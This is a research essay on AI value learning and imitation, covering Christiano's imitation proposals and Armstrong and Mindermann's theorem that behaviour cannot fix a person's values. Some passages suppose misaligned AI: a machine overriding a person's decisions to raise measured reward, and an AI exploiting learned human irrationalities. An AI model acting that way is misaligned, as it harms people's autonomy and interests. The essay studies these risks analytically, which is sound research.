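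He also doubted that a system made up of well-meaning simulated people would itself behave well. In the version he had heard, each simulated person works for at most a day on a small piece of the problem. A roomful of well-meaning clerks could carry out a calculation that none of them understands, and their good intentions would have no influence on what it does.

Christiano agreed that these difficulties were legitimate and that exact imitation was implausible. He hoped to make imperfect copies safe by having a smarter overseer check each new system with some insight into its reasoning. The overseer could be the assisted human from the previous round. He wanted errors to make a system less competent without making it pursue harmful goals. He thought the disagreement about the clerks was over whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

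The risk of a serious fault after many rounds depends heavily on whether later rounds repair earlier errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If faults are permanent, the chance of reaching round 50 without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each round instead has an even chance of repairing any fault it inherits, the chance that the system is faulty levels off at about 2%. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a recent version of the optimistic view. The hope is that the first AIs people rely on will improve their own alignment and wisdom, so they needn't be perfect as long as they start out good enough. But a system with a serious fault might be a poor judge of what needs repairing.

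### The robot that learns to drop the blocks

A copy can also go wrong in the first round. Christiano's *Against mimicry* starts with the appeal of a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. It would apparently never do anything its user wouldn't, so it wouldn't plot to take over the world unless the user would. This depends on the system being able to match the user. Machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, so Christiano expects most realistic systems to be unable to imitate their users exactly in any rich domain.

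In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot's hands are slower, so it needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

The table compares three policies to find the best imitation the robot can manage, assuming the robot's failures look identical to the person's. For each policy, it gives the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing on a given trial, and the KL divergence in both directions, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

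| Robot's policy | Chance of a match | D(robot‖person) | D(person‖robot) | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 5% | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | ∞ | 0% |
| Succeed slowly half the time | 2.5% | ∞ | ∞ | 50% |
| Always succeed slowly | 0% | ∞ | ∞ | 100% |

The person fails one time in 20, so for a robot that always fails, D(robot‖person) is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20. If the robot ever succeeds slowly, this divergence is infinite, because the person never takes 10 seconds. By this measure, and by the chance of a match, the best imitator is the robot that never stacks the blocks. The person wants a slow success but has never demonstrated one.

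A reply in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes measuring the divergence from the person to the robot instead. This is the D(π‖π̂) of the doughnut example, and in many cases it does push a copy to cover everything the person does. Here, though, the person usually succeeds in 3 seconds and the robot never can, so D(person‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does and can't be used to distinguish a useful robot from a useless one.

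We could fix the example by ignoring speed and recording only whether the blocks end up stacked. The robot could then match the person perfectly by stacking the blocks in 95% of trials and deliberately dropping them in the other 5%. But we would be ignoring speed because we know that the person cares about the stack and not about the seven extra seconds. For a surgeon or a goalkeeper, seven seconds might matter more than anything else. When a system can't copy everything, someone has to decide which differences matter, and that again requires knowing something about what the person wants.

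Learned measures of similarity can fail in the same way. In one common approach, a second system learns to tell human behaviour from machine behaviour, and the imitator learns to fool it. Taylor and colleagues warn that if the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers but not correct ones. Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. The second system may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. The machine then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores very few points, although it could have matched the human's score by other means.

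### Meeting halfway

Christiano's proposed fix, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to adapt to the machine as well. He describes a game with three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI learning the task, and Eva is another AI that looks at each attempt and guesses which of the two made it. Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

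In the block-stacking case, Eva soon learns that only Hugh finishes in 3 seconds, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds to give Arthur, the machine, a successful performance it can copy. In the video game, Hugh stops collecting stars and looks for points that Arthur can also get.

Both AIs are rewarded only for how the guessing turns out, so neither is trying to bring about any result in the world. All the effort to achieve the task comes from Hugh's decisions. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Eva is clever enough to recognise a catastrophic action, she will conclude that Hugh would not have taken it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

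The drawback is that Arthur learns to do only what he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it can be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. Reaching Arthur's full abilities requires bootstrapping, and Christiano was less certain that it would work here than in his other proposals. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells them apart, either by trial and error or because Eva can explain her guesses.

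Meeting halfway solves the block-stacking case because Hugh knows that a slow success is still a success. His knowledge of what he wants replaces the missing mistake model. The method works only if he can complete the task and recognise when he has. For tasks he cannot complete, he again depends on assistants from earlier rounds.

### The cost of stopping at human level

Imitation may also be a difficult way to reach even human-level performance. Taylor and colleagues give the examples of an engineer designing a new type of jet engine and a topologist answering mathematical questions. To imitate either, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the person, which could be significantly harder to learn than the engineering itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Go player. He thinks a program that could beat him would be easier to build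 than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's.

In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter expects imitators to waste effort on human quirks irrelevant to the task, whereas a system pursuing a goal can limit its model of people to what the goal requires. The reply is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would also have to model people's strategic thinking, so the two kinds of system may be about equally hard to build. This reply is more convincing for an AI that takes over the world than for one that designs jet engines, because a system can design engines well while knowing very little about people.

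In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much slowdown would be acceptable in a safe method. Yudkowsky understood one version of the scheme to be a million times slower than its rivals, and both agreed that this was unacceptable. Christiano thought that a method even ten times slower was almost totally doomed.

Shah applies the same reasoning to performance in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018). He says economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that exceed human performance if safe methods don't. He mentions this only in passing, without evidence. These incentives would vary from job to job. A company that wants its invoices processed may be satisfied with a copy of a good clerk that works all night cheaply. A company designing computer chips has much more to gain from a system that outperforms its best engineers, and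 may lose customers if a competitor gets one first.

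## 2017 to 2018: proof that behaviour and simplicity do not determine values

Armstrong argues that a machine can't learn a person's values and the mistake model together from the same data without more assumptions. Shah reports this when introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, in response to the possibility that a machine could learn the mistake model if researchers can't write it by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the result in a paper they first posted in December 2017 and presented a year later at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

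### Pairs that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R a *compatible pair* if p applied to R gives the observed policy π, written p(R) = π. As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the observer knows the whole policy and only needs to choose among the compatible pairs.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. They prove this by pairing the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the given policy, which makes the pair compatible by construction. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, infinitely many fit the policy. The theorem also has a converse, that if a planner can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so.

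Behaviour therefore excludes combinations of planner and reward function, but no reward function on its own. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy π from someone with reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. The observer can't calculate it without P(p), which gives the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in.

This ambiguity remains even though the policy already covers every situation the person could face, unlike the one that Cao and colleagues resolved with a second environment.

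### Choosing A 73% of the time

The noisy-choice model gives a small example. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, so that β × (value of A − value of B) = 1. Three of the many solutions are:

| β | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of picking A | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | A |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | A, but only slightly |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | B |

A machine that only has to hand over A or B should hand over A under either of the first two solutions. The difference between those solutions matters if the machine has to weigh this person's wish against someone else's. Under the third solution it should hand over B, because a negative β describes someone who usually picks the option they value less.

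Observing more choices doesn't settle which solution is right. Suppose the person also picks B over C 88% of the time, which makes β × (value of B − value of C) equal to 2. We now know that the gap in value between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but not how large either gap is or which option in each pair the person values more. Asking the person doesn't help either, since anyone who believes the third solution can treat the answers as mistakes too.

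### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that exist for any policy and can be constructed without any insight into the person. They call these pairs degenerate. The table shows each pair for the doughnut buyer, and what a machine choosing for him would do if it maximised that pair's reward function.

| Reading of the man | Planner | Reward function | What the machine would do |
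|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what he does |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what he does |
| Indifferent | Follows his policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

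On the rational reading, the person never makes a mistake. If he buys a doughnut, buying a doughnut was his goal at that moment, and if he complains about it afterwards, complaining was his goal too. A machine that adopted this reading would copy him, so inferring his reward function would gain nothing over imitation.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often face several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so we might expect the rule to exclude them. The paper's main contribution is an argument that it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. The argument has five steps:

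1. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it.
2. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the rational one, the reward function checks whether an action matches the policy, and the planner loops over the actions to find the one that scores highest.
3. Now take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and add the instructions from steps 1 and 2. The result is a program for a degenerate pair that is at most c bits longer, where c is the length of those instructions. So all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest possible explanation.
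4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as in the third row of the 73% example. This also takes only a short instruction, so any sensible account of a person has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.
5. The sensible account is itself probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and c is 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. If the sensible account needs 5,000 bits more than the minimum, it is at least 4,800 bits longer than any of them. An explanation's probability is usually taken to halve with each extra bit, so the observer would give the sensible account almost no probability.

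The first four steps are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language. The assumption is necessary because someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible account is a single 0 and the programs for all other accounts are pages long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with three kinds of evidence. First, a sensible account of a person's mistakes has to state how large each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference the account would have to include. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some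 participants in a study of gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from errors without finding one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures of them, such as one that describes a man as indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the rest.

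### What a wrong choice could cost

A cautious machine might look for a policy that is acceptable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly this can go. The theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the machine's policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Here V*(R) is the best total reward possible under R, and V^π(R) is the total from following π. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function.

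A reward function R and its negative, −R, show why. Suppose total rewards under R range from −10 to 10. A policy that earns 4 when 10 was possible has a regret of 6. If the person's reward function is really −R, the same policy earns −4, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one must be 10 or more. In the worst case, a machine that can't tell R from −R can do no better than a policy that earns 0, which has a regret of 10 either way. This limit wouldn't apply to a machine that had good grounds for rejecting −R.

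Even a machine that has found the right pair isn't necessarily safe. The person's policy includes what he does when someone manipulates him, for instance with a misleading advert. With the right pair, the machine can recognise the manipulation, because by his own reward function his actions after the advert earn much less reward than they could. But his ordinary mistakes also earn less than they could, so by the same measure the machine would score better by taking his decisions away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

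### Alice and Bob play poker

Someone who prefers the worse option on purpose is hard to take seriously, so *Poker example* describes a more natural case, which Xavier O'Rourke devised. In the version in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely from the cards alone, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money she has already bet.

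Alice may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, hoping he will be in a better mood later. Either way, her best move depends on what she believes about his cards.

| What Alice believes | If she wants the money | If she wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Bob probably has the weaker hand | Call | Fold |
| Bob probably has the two tens | Fold | Call |

When Alice calls in a poker hand against Bob, she might want the money and expect to win, or want to lose to Bob and expect to lose. These goals are opposites in this hand, but she could be rational in either case. Her beliefs are part of her planner, so once again an observer who doesn't know them doesn't fully know her planner.

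*Poker example* suggests that watching Alice for longer might not be enough. If she played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may have wanted Bob to enjoy beating a worthy opponent. If she goes home with him, he may be a consolation prize. She may not answer truthfully if asked, since people have strong reasons to mislead about both their attractions and their poker strategy. We could give her more options, such as raising the bet, but then we'd also have to consider more beliefs about how Bob would respond.

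Armstrong later conceded much of this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He accepts that in real life we would expect to work out Alice's motive from how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he thinks we could do so only because we already assume a great deal about how people work, such as that they tend to confide in close friends. Without these assumptions, there is a possible agent who wants Bob yet behaves in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money. Such an agent wouldn't seem human to us, but we couldn't identify it from its behaviour. Armstrong therefore describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and he hopes to borrow the assumptions that people already use to understand each other.

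### Looking inside Alice

The theorems apply to an observer who sees only behaviour, so they might not apply to one who also sees how Alice reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix gives two programs that she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates the same chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Alice calls in this hand under either program, but someone reading the code would conclude that she wants money if she is running the first and wants Bob if she is running the second.

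That conclusion relies on the labels in the code. If the quantity labelled as Alice's chance of winning were really Bob's, each program would have the opposite motive. Brains don't have labels, so an observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* also points out that when you imagine what someone else wants, your brain contains a model of their wants as well as your own, so an observer needs a rule for telling which are yours. Armstrong agrees that his approach assumes the judgments of better and worse in a person's mental models correspond to that person's actual preferences.

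An observer can know everything about an agent's workings and still not know what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, marked X. We could say that pressing X changes what the agent wants, gives it an instruction it wants to obey, or forces it to act against its wishes. Because the switching rule is the agent's entire program, there is no hidden mechanism that could show which description is right.

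### What a normative assumption adds

A machine can rank some compatible pairs above others if it makes a normative assumption, which no behavioural data can confirm. In the 73% example, if we assume that β is positive, we can conclude that the person prefers A. To find out by how much, we'd also have to assume a value for β.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests richer assumptions. One is that regret, in the everyday sense, shows that an outcome differed from what the person expected. Another is that what people say in certain circumstances is roughly true. For example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee speaking to the whole office. A machine can observe both kinds of evidence in behaviour, but someone has to decide to give them special weight.

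More data can't replace such a decision. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers giving a machine the policies of every human being along with all of psychology, fiction and Wikipedia. The theorem still applies, because a psychology paper is also human behaviour. A machine could predict every word of the paper and still treat it as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech, as evidence about the speaker but not necessarily about the subject.

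It is unclear how much someone would have to add. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for the machine to learn the distinction and then interpret the psychology literature as people intend it. In his pessimistic scenario, the brain uses much of the same machinery for biases and preferences. He argues that the anchoring bias, the effect of the social security numbers on prices, is formally very similar to a taste. In that scenario, the machine would learn categories that match the examples but fail on new cases, and greater intelligence wouldn't fix them.

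### Objections from the conference reviewers

One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The fifth step does depend on such evidence, because it concerns how complicated human mistakes are, but the theorems don't, since they hold for every policy, including those that no human follows.

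The same reviewer noted that researchers already knew IRL couldn't recover the true reward, and that existing methods still performed close to the expert. This is a fair defence of using IRL to match an expert, because any compatible pair is enough for that. It doesn't apply to a machine meant to correct the expert's mistakes, because different compatible pairs imply different mistakes.

Another reviewer thought that the first theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' result, and advised emphasising simplicity. The reviewer also thought that the simplicity argument needed more justification for its crucial assumption, that the sensible account is much more complex than the policy. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, and the published paper presents the claim as a conjecture.

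The conjecture still has a gap. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* defends it by arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy. But something that contains more information can be shorter to write down. A list of the first million square numbers is very long, while the rule "multiply each whole number by itself" is short and also gives the squares that aren't on the list. The sensible account of a person might be a rule of this kind, and even the simplest explanation of the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the truth, and Occam's razor would favour the truth.

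Even in that case, simplicity would be a poor guide to whether the person wants something or its opposite. Control engineers often describe a goal as a penalty to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and a program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest. If a machine finds that a person's brain drives some quantity down, that finding doesn't show whether the quantity measures something the person dislikes.

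### Objections from physics and evolution

Physicists can also invent endless theories that fit all the data, but this doesn't worry them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could tell them apart, and an engineer could use either one. Two accounts of what a person wants can also make the same predictions, but a machine will do very different things depending on which one it acts on.

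A commenter on that post gives an example in which neither account is absurd. A man drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. On one account, the coffee is a mistake, since he would rather not need it to wake up, and a machine would help him drink less. On the other, he would want heroin if he tried it, so his mistake is not trying it. Both accounts predict his behaviour perfectly. Most people would reject the second immediately, but they would do so because of their existing beliefs about addiction and what is good for someone.

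Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to get the missing facts from evolution. This approach would assume that brains evolved to achieve something with limited time and energy, try to explain apparent mistakes as shortcuts that were efficient in our ancestors' surroundings, and then infer people's goals. Like Christiano, they also don't equate people's goals with reproductive success.

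Natural selection also acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve but was perfectly anti-rational would eat just as well as one that wanted food, and would leave as many offspring. Biology could still favour the ordinary reading if the anti-rational brain needed more tissue or energy, but that would again be an argument from simplicity, and it would still be unclear which quantities count as wants. Facts about brains and their history may well make one account much more useful to a scientist than another. Using that account to decide what a machine should do for the person requires a further assumption, that the useful account identifies what is worth serving.

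### The objection that people don't maximise rewards

A more basic objection is that people have no reward function in their heads. Their behaviour may come from habits, drives and social rules that don't divide into one part that sets goals and another that pursues them. If so, there is no true pair of planner and reward function to find, and it makes little sense to measure a machine's regret against the person's "real" reward function.

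The first theorem still holds despite this objection, because it applies to any policy, whatever produced it. Armstrong largely accepts the premise, and writes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that human values don't exist in the world in a form that a machine could simply learn. The objection is a bigger problem for the hope behind ambitious value learning than for the proof. A machine that helps the doughnut buyer must still serve some of his habits, drives and rules and correct others, and his behaviour doesn't determine which ones belong in each group.

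## From 2018: whether people's way of reading each other can fill the gap

A colleague watches the doughnut buyer slow down at the bakery window, go in anyway and come out looking sheepish. She concludes that he wanted to resist and failed. If she is right, she seems to have done what Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible. The observer in their theorem knows the buyer's whole policy and still can't tell what he wants, and she has seen far less of him than that.

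Armstrong responds to this objection in *Is my result wrong?*, where he says he also found the theorem counter-intuitive at first. People estimate what others want just by watching them. The others often agree with the estimate, and it helps predict what they do next. He answers that the theorem and the objection are both correct, because people never start from behaviour alone. They also bring assumptions, which are roughly the same for everyone.

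### Why people agree about each other

On Armstrong's account, humans have an empathy module, E, which takes in someone's behaviour and produces an estimate of what they want. A prediction module, P, uses that estimate to work out what they will do. Armstrong thinks these modules vary little from person to person, because evolution is lazy. Suppose two observers, H and J, watch a third person, K. Write h for what K visibly does in ordinary circumstances, and h* for the same history as K knows it from the inside. Then

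E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h*)

The two observers reach similar conclusions, which are also close to K's own view. This requires only that all three people interpret K's behaviour in nearly the same way, not that the behaviour determines K's wants. The estimates also predict K's behaviour well, because P evolved alongside E.

K's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Three thermometers from the same factory will agree even if they all read two degrees too high. Armstrong would reply that there is no better standard to check against. He argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that the assumptions people use to interpret each other are part of what defines human values.

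An exchange under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* shows how strong these assumptions are. A commenter imagines two people running businesses, one trying to make a profit and the other trying to make a loss but perfectly bad at it, and doubts that anyone could tell them apart. Shah replies that if someone told him this about two real businesses, he wouldn't believe it, because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want. Given the theorem, he is surprised by how well people infer goals, and he isn't sure why they can. Another commenter suggests that we do this by simulating other people on a brain much like theirs, and points out that we have more trouble with people whose brains work unusually.

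### Angry weather

Armstrong's main evidence that this ability depends on built-in assumptions is that it also makes mistakes. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he notes that people attribute motives to the wind, the stars, the stock market and animals. He argues that weakening the empathy module would reduce these mistakes but cause more mistakes about humans. Because the module works on some things and fails badly on others, he concludes that it comes from human evolution, not pure logic. He expects humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives however much information they had.

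The misfires are good evidence that people apply strong assumptions where they don't hold, but weaker evidence that the assumptions are inborn. A child who has spent years learning about people might also apply those lessons to a storm. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* questions the common assumption that empathy is so complex that it must have evolved separately as a special module. A commenter on Armstrong's post also thinks that much of the ability can be learned. People have long traded with distant civilisations whose members thought very differently, and we can learn to read animals once we get used to their signals.

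The reply to this commenter is that people everywhere recognise anger, aggression and fear, so even a distant trader's mind is very familiar compared with all the minds that could exist. Armstrong similarly thinks we would find the aliens of *Star Trek* easier to understand than the people of seventh-century China, because the aliens are mostly modern humans with a few traits exaggerated.

If people mostly learn to read each other from experience, a machine might learn to do it in much the same way. If evolution supplied most of the ability, AI designers may need to build it in or show the machine where to find it.

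### Predicting people and serving them

People who find it natural to say that the man wants to lose weight may feel that they are reporting a fact about him. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that they are taking a stance, a way of interpreting something for some purpose. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the *physical stance* and the *intentional stance*. In the physical stance, we treat an object as matter obeying the laws of physics, which works well for planets. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly, which works well for a Go-playing program.

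Armstrong adds a *preference stance*, in which we treat something as having preferences that it may pursue badly. In practice this can look just like the intentional stance, since Dennett also allows for mistaken beliefs and lapses, but the two have different purposes. We take the intentional stance to predict what someone will do, as the baker does when deciding how many doughnuts to fry. We take the preference stance to find out what someone wants so that we can help them get it, as a friend does when deciding whether to suggest a different street.

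These purposes feel like one because a single process serves both in humans. According to Armstrong, it was apparently easier for humans to evolve to predict people using the goals those people think they have than to evolve a separate predictor. The colleague who sees that the man regrets his doughnut also predicts him better, but only because of how her brain works. An observer without that kind of brain might predict him perfectly using some other account, and would have no reason to prefer hers.

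This also explains why her account seems so simple. "Thor is angry" is a short explanation of a thunderstorm for someone who already knows what anger is. A full version for a machine would have to include an account of anger, which would make it far longer than the equations of electromagnetism. In the previous section's illustration, the sensible account of a person took 5,000 bits more than the shortest one. The colleague hardly notices those extra bits because her brain already contains them. Armstrong concludes that human empathy helps with value learning only if we can get it into an AI.

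Armstrong's own plan was for people to supply the missing assumptions. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a research agenda in which people give the AI the right assumptions, definitions and method for combining preferences, and the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong sees an advantage in taking the assumptions from how people read each other, instead of learning one person's values directly. The same way of interpreting people can be applied to both Alice and Bob, whereas learning Alice's values gives no information about Bob's.

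A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that a brain's method of inferring preferences is just as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier, but doesn't think either task is insoluble. The commenter also raises a difficulty that resembles the problem with imitation. Suppose I think you want one thing, but would realise on reflection that you want another. A machine that copies my way of reading you will copy my first, mistaken judgment, unless it also has an account of how I go wrong.

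A machine that did acquire the ability could also misuse it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI learning people's values will inevitably also learn their irrationalities, which it could use to exploit them. A shopping assistant that knows about the man's weakness for the smell of frying could steer him away from the bakery, but a bakery with the same knowledge could lure him in by blowing the smell into the street.

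### An alien studies humans

Armstrong has also imagined how a well-informed observer without human empathy might misread people. A benevolent alien studying humans notices that they say different things in public and in private, and when emotional and when calm. In her own species, people are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

She finds plenty of support. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and go out of their way to serve them. Their behaviour matches the praise, so she concludes that the praise is sincere and the mockery is perhaps a bonding ritual. When she reads an essay that calmly describes strong feelings as authentic, she takes it as a rare moment of honesty.

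The humans then try to correct her by taking her aside and explaining calmly, which is the kind of speech she ignores. She politely agrees, because she thinks calm agreement is a local custom that commits nobody to anything. When they realise this, they stage an emotional public announcement instead. This seems odd to her because they planned it in private, so she adds a rule that emotional public statements of privately formed views are insincere too. The new rule is true, but it makes her harder to correct.

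Armstrong distinguishes two claims. The strong one is that she could never learn how human minds work, however much time and reasoning she put into it. The weaker one, which the story mainly supports, is that she couldn't do it in a reasonable time with the resources she has. He isn't sure the problem is unsolvable, and says a few key assumptions plus a lot of observation might be enough. But he takes the story as a warning that she may need more assumptions than we expect.

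One reader suggested that the alien could settle the matter by finding a fact that people have a motive to lie about, and checking whether their public or private statements about it were more accurate. This would work for facts she can verify independently, such as how much money someone has, but it is harder to apply to what someone wants, which is what she is trying to find out. Even humans don't entirely agree on the assumption the alien lacks, that calm private speech is generally more sincere. Another reader denied it, arguing that some people use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back.

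### Doorknobs and wants

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain works, disputes that an AI would need anything like an empathy module. In the discussion under *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he agrees that people simulate each other, and that this affects whether we care about someone's suffering. But he thinks understanding what people want is a separate ability, which a machine could learn the way anyone learns an ordinary concept.

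His first example is the doorknob. A child's brain sorts what it sees into categories without being told their names. After the child has heard people say "doorknob" in ten different situations, the brain finds the category that was active in all of them and attaches the word to it, without needing a special doorknob module. Some objects remain unclear, and if you ask whether one is a doorknob, people may ask what exactly you mean.

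His second example is a fault that can't be reduced to one visible feature. On your first day at a factory, you follow a worker called Alice. Several times a day she says that the big machine is "flooping" and hits it. You gradually learn that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place, though none of these is always present. You can now recognise most cases of flooping, and Alice may also be unsure about the rest.

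Byrnes proposes teaching a machine about wants in the same way:

1. The machine learns to predict people from unlabelled data, such as videos, and forms its own categories as it does so.
2. People label examples of one particular want, such as wanting to take a walk, and the machine finds what they have in common.
3. People do the same for other wants, such as wanting to braid one's hair or to be accepted.
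4. After enough of these, the machine forms the general concept of wanting.

One labelled example might be that if a person in a normal state of mind says "I want to do X", they probably want to do X. Byrnes thinks even an alien with different motives and biases could learn the concept this way, as long as it modelled the world roughly as we do. The more labels people provide, the less the learner's own assumptions matter. With an astronomical number of labels, the machine could look up every answer and wouldn't need to generalise at all.

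He doesn't think this contradicts the theorem, which is about fitting people to a mathematical model of an agent with a reward function. He compares that to hammering a square peg into a round hole, and isn't surprised that there is no objectively best way to do it.

Armstrong replies that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category has fuzzy edges, whereas wants are interpretations we place on agents. He argues that even complete physical knowledge doesn't determine which interpretation is correct.

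The two disagree less than this suggests. The theorem applies to an observer with no labels, but Byrnes provides labels. Each label records a human judgment, so the labels supply the normative assumption. Armstrong describes the same process in *Is my result wrong?*, using the example of programmers building a clickbait detector. They collect examples, train a neural network on them and adjust it until the results look right. They choose the examples and judge the results by their own sense of which headlines people click on but don't really want to read. Armstrong doesn't object to this, as long as they realise they are putting their own judgments into the system and check whether other people share them.

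Byrnes's method seems adequate for central cases. If a man is banging on the inside of a locked door and shouting, nearly everyone would say that he wants to get out. Armstrong can call this an interpretation, but since nearly everyone shares it, a machine that learned it from labels would do the right thing.

The doughnut buyer is a borderline case. Many people, if asked whether he wants the doughnut, would say it depends on what you mean. We can say the same about a strange door handle and still open the door. But a machine that has to decide whether to order the doughnut needs an answer, and the labelled examples don't provide one if the people who wrote them disagreed. It could ask for more labels, but then people would be deciding the answer, which is roughly what Armstrong means by an interpretation.

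A powerful AI would also meet such cases more often than people do. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* warns that an AI searching through many more possible actions than a person would often apply the person's concepts to unfamiliar situations, where they give bad answers. Armstrong responds with the example of the belief that one should help someone who is drowning. This clearly applies to a child struggling in a river, but less clearly to a diver holding her breath on purpose. He proposes that the AI treat the preference as strong in clear cases and weaker as cases become less clear. He later worked on how to extend a concept sensibly beyond the examples it was learned from. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that can recognise hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

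### Inferring one value from another

Most of what a person cares about never shows up in their behaviour. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. An AI can observe only a small sample of anyone's values and has to predict the rest, which he calls the *value generalization problem*. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. A program that picks the next song only has to predict musical taste, but one that can cause unprecedented events has to predict what people would think of those too.

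Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard by comparing that person with other listeners. But many situations are too personal for such comparisons, and an unprecedented event has no earlier cases to draw on. De Font-Reaulx points out that people can still judge what others want in these situations. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

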